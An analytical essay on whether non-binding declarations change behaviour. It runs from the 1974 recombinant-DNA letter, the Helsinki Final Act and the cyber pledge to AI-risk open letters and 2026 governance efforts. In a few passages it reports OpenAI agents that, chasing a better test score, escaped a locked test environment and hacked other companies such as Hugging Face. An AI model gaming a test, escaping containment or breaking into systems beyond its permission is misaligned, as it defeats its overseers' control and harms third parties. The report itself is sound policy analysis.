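In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He deliberately broke the rules on recombinant DNA and, more seriously, those on human subjects. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigation's report to relevant applications. In another case, the NIH suspended Charles Thomas's recombinant DNA grants at Harvard for five months over missing paperwork before clearing him.

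#### Why they complied

Money was only part of the reason scientists complied. Cook-Deegan thinks they did so at first because they were worried about the hazard itself, and later because they saw that a breach could turn the public against their field. *Trust in Science*, an article about a proposed ban on heritable gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers feared "crippling restrictions" if the public debated the matter. Members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the research, but none passed. On this account, scientists accepted modest limits to avoid stricter ones from politicians, so the text still guided their conduct but would not have worked without that threat.

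The pause also placed little burden on researchers. It covered two types of experiment for seven months, in a field small enough for its leaders to fit in one conference centre. Cook-Deegan doubts that researchers would have followed the later guidelines as closely if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that the feared hazards were not appearing. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local regulation around Boston helped the biotechnology industry to operate there.

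In the same years and the same field of science, a letter backed by a funder fared better than a binding treaty with no means of verification. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but their government adopted no explicit guidelines. It had joined the treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the conference, yet it went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

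### The Helsinki Final Act

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975: the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe. Under its own terms, the Act was not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty. The Soviet Union wanted it mainly because the signatories declared Europe's post-war borders inviolable. In return, it accepted a principle on respect for human rights and promises about family visits, travel and information.

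LeBlanc (2002), in a review also titled *The Helsinki Effect*, points out that the signatories affirmed both human rights and non-intervention in each other's internal affairs, which seemed contradictory. According to LeBlanc, most observers at the time assumed that non-intervention would take precedence. A Soviet official could sign, confident that it would override the commitment to human rights.

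Soviet citizens read the Helsinki Final Act differently. The signatories had promised to publish the text at home, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full, which made the government's promises common knowledge. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to collect evidence of violations and send it to the signatory governments. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Final Act in their manifesto, Charter 77. These dissidents were asking their rulers to keep promises they had already signed.

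The reports needed influential readers. In 1976, the US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance with the Final Act. The Act provided for follow-up meetings, held in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna between 1977 and 1989, where Western diplomats could raise the cases of named prisoners. In 1978, private citizens in New York founded Helsinki Watch, which later grew into Human Rights Watch.

The first results were terrible for the monitors. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. By September 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still free and active, and they announced its closure. Anyone judging the Final Act then, seven years after it was signed, would probably have called it a failure.

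Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the Helsinki Final Act was a great success that changed the agenda of East-West relations, gave the opposition a common platform, and contributed directly to the end of communism in the Soviet bloc. Osnos and Cartner (2023), in *Would You Believe . . . The Helsinki Accords Changed the World?*, also give it a large role, though Holly Cartner is a former director of Helsinki Watch and so has some stake in the answer. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington research institute, disagrees. It attributes the collapse to the bloc's own economic, political and moral weakness, to resentment of Russian rule, and to pressure from Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. It argues that people who queued for food every day would have lost faith in the system without a diplomatic text. But it accepts that the Helsinki process made it harder to portray the West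 as warmongering and may have strengthened reformers inside the ruling parties.

Albania offers a rough comparison. It was the only communist state in Europe that refused to take part, and its communists also lost power, in 1992. The earlier fall of neighbouring regimes may have been part of the cause, but the case suggests that a country could leave communism without having signed. Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to send troops in 1989 probably explains the timing better than anything signed in 1975.

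Thomas's narrower claim is much better supported. The groups named themselves after the Final Act, quoted it and organised their reports around its provisions. It guided these groups, who had not signed it, while the signatory whose conduct mattered most spent a decade trying to jail them.

### One sentence about nuclear war

Reagan and Gorbachev met for the first time in Geneva in November 1985. They agreed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Reagan had been using almost the same words since 1982. Neither leader promised to dismantle any weapons, and both countries kept building them. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked the following year at around 70,000.

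Large cuts followed. In 1987 the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which their countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let inspectors from the other side watch. The sentence itself reappeared in the preamble of the 1991 START treaty, which limited long-range weapons. These treaties can't simply be credited to the Geneva statement, because Gorbachev had strong reasons of his own to cut military spending, and Leonid Brezhnev had already said in 1981 that it was madness to count on winning a nuclear war. The statement may have shown each side that the other's leader would say such a thing in public, which was useful after the tension of the early 1980s. The measurable reductions came from the treaties, which set numerical limits and provided for inspections.

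On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, issued the sentence again as a joint statement. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. Three days into the invasion, President Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert, and Russian officials later hinted repeatedly that Russia might use nuclear weapons.

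Strictly speaking, Russia did not break its word. The five leaders had ruled out nuclear war, and Russia was fighting a conventional one. They had also said that nuclear weapons should "deter aggression, and prevent war", and Moscow could present its threats as a way of deterring the West from joining in. Putin repeated the statement against nuclear war that August, in a message to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia could sign the statement in January, threaten its opponents with nuclear weapons during its invasion, and repeat the statement in August, so the statement did not settle much about how Russia should behave.

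No one has used a nuclear weapon in the war, but no one had in the previous 76 years either, and fear of retaliation explains this at least as well as the 2022 text does. At best, the text gave other governments familiar words to quote back at Moscow. In November 2022 the leaders' declaration of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons inadmissible. This was more useful because it covered threats, which Russia was making.

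### The Obama-Xi pledge on commercial hacking

By 2015 American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with such thefts in May 2014, and in April 2015 President Barack Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions over them. That August the press reported that he was preparing to impose sanctions. Xi Jinping, who was due in Washington in September, sent a senior security official ahead to negotiate.

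On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies an advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, such as the recent theft of about 22 million people's personnel records from an American government agency by hackers whom US officials linked to China. They also set up a hotline and twice-yearly talks between ministers. Britain obtained a similar promise from China in October, and the G20 endorsed the principle in November.

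The early evidence was mixed. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into a customer's systems the next day, and into several others in the following weeks. The longer record looked better. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its interests. It had seen 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, but they had become much rarer. From late 2015 to mid-2016, it found only 13 of the groups still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

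But FireEye dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Xi was then tightening control of the Chinese army and pursuing corruption in its ranks, which would have discouraged officers from stealing on the side for companies that paid them. The American charges date from the same months. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, and the hackers who remained were becoming more selective and harder to detect, so better technique may explain some of the fall.

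The pledge may have prolonged a decline in hacking that had already begun. A leader who was already reining in his hackers could make the promise without giving up much, as Aumann's objection to cheap talk would predict, and the threat of sanctions gave him a reason to make it that month. Because he made it in public beside Obama, a quick return to the old practice would have hurt him more.

The effect did not last. In 2017, under President Donald Trump, the ministers' talks were replaced by a new format that met only once, and in 2018 the two countries began a trade war. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month US prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with China's civilian intelligence service to steal from more than 45 technology companies. By then much of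 the hacking had apparently moved from the army to that service, whose operators were more skilled. China denied the accusations. Denial was easy because whether a theft broke the pledge depended on its purpose, and a thief who took the design of a jet engine could say it was for the air force.

### What the successes had in common

| Text | Act that people could recognise | Who kept watch | Who could make a breach costly |
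|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists' letter, 1974 | Two listed types of experiment | Colleagues and journalists | NIH; in Britain, the Medical Research Council |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Jailing critics, refusing exit visas | Local monitoring groups, Helsinki Watch | Western governments, to a limited extent |
| Nuclear-war sentence, 1985 and 2022 | None short of nuclear war itself | Rival intelligence agencies | No one, until separate treaties |
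| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Theft of trade secrets, if its purpose was known | Security companies, US intelligence | US prosecutors and the Treasury |

The texts that guided people named a specific act. A biologist could check a planned experiment against the list in the 1974 letter, and so could others in the lab. The nuclear sentence is far more famous, but a government could not tell from it which threats, deployments or invasions were ruled out. Compliance with the cyber pledge can be only partly checked, because an outsider can see that a file was taken but has to guess at the motive.

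Most of the watchers, including Orlov's group, the reporter at *Science* and the security companies, took on the job without being appointed. A drafter can make watching much easier by insisting on publication, as the Helsinki negotiators did, and by choosing an act that leaves traces. But watching was not enough on its own. The Moscow group carefully documented violations for six years and could not stop the arrests of its own members.

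Getting people to follow a declaration they cared little about took someone with money or power, and it helped if they had it already. The NIH was already funding the research when Berg and his colleagues wrote their letter, which asked it by name to take the matter over. The American government had its sanctions ready before Xi arrived. In both cases, the text identified which acts to punish, and an existing power gave people a reason to comply. The pledge lost much of its effect when Washington let the regular talks lapse and turned to a wider trade dispute.

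Four famous cases cannot show which of these conditions is essential, and including the many forgotten declarations would probably make the record look worse. The biologists could also pause for seven months and lose little, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce. Their pause is the most encouraging precedent for AI developers, but AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so no public funder has the power over them that the NIH had over the biologists. Anyone enforcing a declaration about AI would need to control something else that developers cannot do without, such as chips, electricity or permission to sell.

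## Making a shared concern public: statements on extinction risk and pacing

Before rival AI developers can agree on a limit, each has to know that the others see a need for one. Researchers at competing labs had long shared their worries in private, but competitors had no reason to expect restraint from worries they couldn't see. Earlier in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI described this problem in a letter about military AI. They accused the US government of playing on each company's fear that the other would give up its ethical limits first. This could succeed only if "none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

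Since 2023, the signers of four open statements have tried to create that kind of knowledge about the dangers of advanced AI as a whole. They ask for a stop in two of the statements, name a risk in another, and ask for the means to slow down in the most recent.

### Asking for a stop

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked every lab to halt "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, during which labs and outside experts would write common safety rules. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter was signed by 31,810 people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and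 the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but no lab paused.

Like the biologists' letter of 1974, the pause letter asked people to stop a specific kind of work. But Paul Berg and his colleagues were giving up experiments of their own, while the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter. Complying would also have hurt OpenAI the most, since its competitors could have used the six months to catch up with GPT-4.

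The limit was less clear than it looked. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) described a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", but a smaller model can be more powerful than a larger one, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He criticised the letter on the same occasion, so his statement is weak evidence that the letter caused the delay.

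In October 2025 the institute released a shorter statement that asked for more. The signers of this Statement on Superintelligence "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists unlikely allies among them, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the pope and five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named two of the best-known signers in its headline. The number of signers passed 50,000 within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and had reached 134,015 by August 2026.

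Such different people could sign the sentence partly because they could interpret it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signer, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

The institute also gave two definitions of superintelligence. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A lab could reach the first threshold well before the second. The signers did not name anyone who would decide when scientists agreed or the public was convinced.

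In a US poll the institute released at the same time, 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll does not show this, because people who did not choose the status quo may have had other complaints about it or no opinion.

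It is hard to find a developer that changed course because of the statement. Nine months later, employees of the leading labs wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which many of them expected to bring superintelligence nearer.

### Naming a risk

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much smaller request. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not specify who should act or what they should do.

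Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three leading labs, signed the statement, though they had not signed the pause letter. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and several Chinese scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, also signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers on the day of publication. The organisers confirmed each one by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta.

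The organisers wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about, and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. The sentence achieved that narrow aim. A minister who had dismissed talk of extinction as science fiction now had to explain why the people building the technology had signed it.

#### How far governments took it up

Two leaders quoted the sentence in full that autumn. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament on 13 September in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She then proposed a world panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it six weeks later in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He argued that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks,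 leaders have a responsibility to act. He announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models for the government, and said he would use the following week's summit at Bletchley Park to seek the first international statement on the nature of the risks.

So both leaders could cite the sentence as a reason to act, in large part because developers had signed it. It is harder to show that the sentence changed what they did. Britain had announced its £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the sentence appeared, and the Commission had proposed its AI Act two years earlier. The sentence is more likely to have influenced the summit, which Sunak announced about a week after it came out, but the British government must have been considering one already.

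Neither leader treated extinction as a reason to limit what developers could build. Sunak said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. This was compatible with the sentence he had just quoted, since governments often call something a global priority and respond with research and meetings.

### Asking for the means to slow down

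By the summer of 2026 the labs' own employees had more specific worries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces how these worries built up. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to get a better score on a test, had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

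A week later, employees of rival labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. They warned that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

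An early version of *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures, and it later had 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the lab Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, explained why he signed in terms familiar from game theory. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" as automated research speeds up progress. He added that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms themselves, before the US government got involved. Schulman had also signed the extinction sentence in 2023, when he was at OpenAI.

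#### What the wording left out

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), admired how the drafters had won so many signatures. They separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "stop", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome might be. People could therefore sign whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or might never be necessary. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that many of the signers wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

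Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected to almost every clause of this compromise. The signers wrote that society may need time to "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that readers would take this to mean AI agents breaking out of test environments, while many signers meant machines that could replace humanity. He would have preferred them to say plainly that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that this would have been better and that the ambiguity was deliberate, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

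He is probably right about the signatures, but the ambiguity makes the common knowledge less valuable. Readers can tell from the text that 1,386 people want something done about AI research that runs too fast, but not how many would support a particular slowdown or what they think would justify one.

The drafters' verb, "pace", did spread. Amodei called his essay of September 2026 "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both talked of "pacing" in the following days. Altman said pacing meant that progress would still be rapid but slower than it could otherwise be. Outsiders cannot observe how fast a lab would otherwise have gone, so almost any lab could claim to be pacing in that sense.

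### Signatures and guidance

| Text | Signatures | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 31,810, from the public at large | AI labs, or else governments | Train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for six months |
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | More than 350 at first, mostly experts and executives | Not stated | Treat the risk as a priority |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 134,015, from the public at large | Not stated | Prohibit development until two conditions hold |
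| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,386, all from frontier companies | US government | Support international work on tools for pacing |

The two requests for a stop are less vague than the two milder texts but have by far the most signatures, because anyone could sign them and many people who do not build AI would be glad to see it stop. The milder texts drew signatures from people who would have to change their own work. A hundred thousand signatures from the public can show a politician that a position is popular, but they give Anthropic very little evidence of what OpenAI will do.

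Timing may explain some of the difference. Employees who signed in July 2026 had just learned that AI agents had hacked another company. Some of them might also have signed a stronger text, but no one offered them one.

The texts also differ in how much they would help a developer that unexpectedly found its newest model could do most of the research for the next one. Under the pause letter, it would have had to stop for at least six months in 2023. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, it might have to stop, depending on how superintelligence is defined and whether research towards it counts as developing it. The extinction sentence would make the discovery seem more serious but wouldn't help the developer decide what to do. *Pacing the Frontier* describes this case, but its request is addressed to the US government, so the developer could continue the research and still support the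 whole text. Those who want a text to settle such cases have since turned to limits, as in the 2025 call for AI red lines and the capability limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026.

Schulman's common knowledge also doesn't provide the confidence that a coordination game requires, that rivals will actually pace. The signatures show that some of a rival's employees are worried, which should raise that confidence, but it's hard to say by how much. Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz reproduces, estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. His staff numbers came from LinkedIn and included many people who do no research, so the percentages understate support among the people who build the models. Signatures from senior staff matter more, but even a chief scientist does not speak for the company.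 Meta's chief scientist signed in July, and in September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown.

### Objections to open letters

Critics say these warnings serve the signers' business, because a company that calls its product a threat to humanity is also telling customers and investors how powerful it is, and because a large company can afford safety rules that would put a small one out of business. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, has repeatedly called the push for regulation an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley also fear that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve those labs' lead. When Olson was writing, Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion in a share offering within days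 of its chief executive's call to slow down.

Hinton and Bengio have no frontier lab to protect, and a ban on superintelligence would hardly suit companies trying to build it. The labs' warnings have also hurt them financially. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell after the September calls and that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering. The objection is stronger against particular proposals than against the warnings, because a speed limit that applies equally to everyone tends to keep the current leaders ahead. The leading lab would give better evidence of good faith by accepting a limit that let its rivals catch up, and OpenAI's chief executive did not sign the one text that asked for such a limit.

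A second complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Experts made this complaint after Sunak's speech, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had already answered that the world must deal with present problems such as misinformation and malicious use while also preparing for worse. Doing both is hard because attention and money are limited, but Sunak did give his new institute both jobs, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The line between present harm and extreme risk has also become less clear since 2023. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage to the company and also made loss of control look less speculative.

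The signers' most awkward problem is that they are still building AI. They usually argue that one lab cannot slow the race by leaving it, and would only give up its place to someone less careful. The two-lab example supports this argument, since a lab that paces alone gets nothing. But Aumann's objection to cheap talk applies, because a lab determined to race would make the same argument. *Pacing the Frontier* is especially open to this objection because its signers promised nothing about their own conduct.

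Employees may have more power over their employers than over the US government. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post pointed to the letter that OpenAI's staff sent their board in November 2023, after it had dismissed Altman. Most of the company threatened to resign, and he was back within days. The same reader doubted that a letter could change US policy on a technology with military uses. Another commenter, who sometimes advises policymakers, disagreed, writing that policymakers know they are not experts, so a credible public warning helps them justify acting. Both could be right about different readers, but the staff in 2023 succeeded because they threatened to quit, which the signers in 2026 did not do.

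### The doubts of September 2026

In September 2026 the labs' leaders took up the concern their employees had raised. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, and within nine hours the four biggest American labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, whose company xAI had been absent from the July statement, wrote that "Dario is right."

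Within days there was good reason to doubt that a slowdown would follow. The executives had agreed in separate posts rather than signing a common text. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed working through, and the labs were likely to differ on those details. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes the opposition. Zuckerberg said every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips most labs depend on, said market forces were enough. Nadella welcomed the idea of pacing but said a handful of entities must not control it.

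Zuckerberg's refusal mattered more because it was public, and the other labs now had to plan for a rival that had declined to join them. They had the same problem with Chinese developers, whom few people expected to join a voluntary slowdown. Olson adds that many American businesses use cheap Chinese models and might revolt if Washington restricted those models to make a slowdown work.

Axios and Martin both call the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, but Martin describes something closer to a coordination game. He says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each would keep going even with that assurance. Martin also explains how the coordination game could become a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and investors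 would probably reward whichever kept going. The larger that reward, the less either company could rely on a promise from the other.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. If he is right, a developer that kept racing while others slowed would gain less than the usual arms-race picture suggests. That depends on whether a small lead in recursive self-improvement stays small, which nobody knows.

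The July signers had addressed their request to the US government, but President Trump responded that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he added that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal standards but did not have to wait for them, or for an exemption from competition law, before starting work on safety.

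## Choosing who issues the text and who must sign it

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* addressed one government, whose president dismissed their warnings in September 2026. On 21 September the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission published a call for control of the most capable AI models, and by the end of that week the United States and China had announced a dialogue. By then the UN General Assembly had been passing resolutions on AI for two and a half years.

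A drafter can go to every state, to a group of willing leaders or to the two strongest powers. The choice affects how many governments the text reaches, how fast they can write it and how precise it can be. It also determines whether the text covers the companies that build frontier models. A count of signatures doesn't show this, because twenty governments can sign even if no leading developer is based in any of their countries.

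### All states: the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, 78/265, on 21 March 2024, from a draft by the United States. In it, member states promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development and call on one another to stop using systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, 78/311, sponsored by China, on helping developing countries build the capacity to use AI. Neither resolution covers military uses.

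That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broader UN agreement called the Pact for the Future. They promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion among governments, and the Assembly set up both in resolution 79/325 of August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence but do not prescribe policy. Companies and civil society groups join governments in the discussion, which is called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

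#### What consensus commits a state to

The Assembly adopted all four texts by consensus, meaning that no state insisted on a vote. States don't sign these resolutions, and a delegation can join the consensus and then explain that it reads a paragraph narrowly or rejects it. Because the resolutions only recommend conduct, a state that lets one pass commits itself to very little, though other governments can later cite the text against it.

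A state can support a General Assembly resolution on AI and later oppose other UN work on AI without breaking any rule, as the United States has done since 2024. Under President Joe Biden, it wrote resolution 78/265 and joined the consensus on China's resolution. In February 2026, under President Donald Trump, it voted against the appointment of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The United States took little or no part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance when it first met that July, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026).

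#### Geneva, July 2026

Few other meetings on AI have had the reach of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries (more than four-fifths of the UN's members) and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa.

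What the co-chairs could report as agreed was thin. Their summary, which the UN's digital technology office reproduces in part in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can build, govern and benefit from it.
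- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Under the last heading, the co-chairs add that cooperation is needed "to identify areas of possible convergence". The delegations' points of convergence therefore included the need to keep looking for others.

None of the four points limits what a developer may build or requires testing before release or the reporting of accidents. A company that discovered its newest model could do most of the research for the next one would find no guidance in them. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, add that the Dialogue largely left out AI in warfare and domestic surveillance and seldom assigned responsibility to particular companies or governments. They want the UN to move on to mandatory disclosure and enforceable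 red lines, but concede that it has no legal authority to turn the talks into enforceable commitments.

The emphasis on access is easier to defend than its critics allow. A minister from a country with almost no data centres has good reason to care more about computing power than about a training run in California. A text that needs everyone's consent will be mostly about what the majority wants, and most countries do not build frontier models. The critics may still be right to object to the assumption that more AI is always good for poorer countries.

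It is also slow. More than 21 months passed between the Global Digital Compact and the first session of the Dialogue it promised. Two weeks after that session closed, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies. The Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027, ten months after the disclosure.

#### The Security Council

The UN Security Council has only 15 members, can meet at short notice and can bind states. It met on 23 September 2026, a day after the Dutch government released the leaders' call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On paper, its membership fits frontier AI well. Its permanent members include the United States and China, as well as France, home of the developer Mistral, and Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

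The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, though, so it could impose a limit on frontier models only after both governments had accepted it. They would have to reach that agreement themselves, which is the hardest part. The Council would be more useful afterwards, in extending the agreement to states that had no say in it.

### Willing leaders: the Call for Control

The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland head the list of names on a text of about a page, published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signers move from AI systems that had recently got round test safeguards and broken into real systems, and from executives' warnings about the pace of development, to three requests:

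- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and evaluation it can trust.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds.

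The Call was written quickly, coming out nine days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing. It was also far more precise than the co-chairs in Geneva were, because a journalist could find out in an afternoon whether two signatory governments share incident reports.

The text is weak on who must act and at what thresholds. The leaders ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but a company can't make anything mandatory for itself, and the signers do not say which government will. States need only "explore" an institution. The thresholds have no values, and nobody has the job of setting them. A developer whose new model could automate research would learn that outsiders should test it before deployment, but not whether the rule applies if it never releases the model and uses it only for its own research. Recursive self-improvement would start with that kind of internal use.

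#### Who signed

The published list has 22 names. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc counts 21 countries, perhaps because Finland appears twice. The list extends beyond Europe. Along with Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, it includes Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Leaders of other countries can still add their names.

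The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to Stanciuc. Britain's absence was odd because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. He may have preferred to avoid committing to this one so that he could propose his own text.

Most of these leaders gave up little at home by signing. They have no frontier lab to slow down, so their signatures, much like those of the general public on the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, are weak evidence that anyone will slow AI development. Signing may have hurt them abroad, since the Trump administration is openly hostile to international bodies that govern AI, and several signatories depend on American chips and protection.

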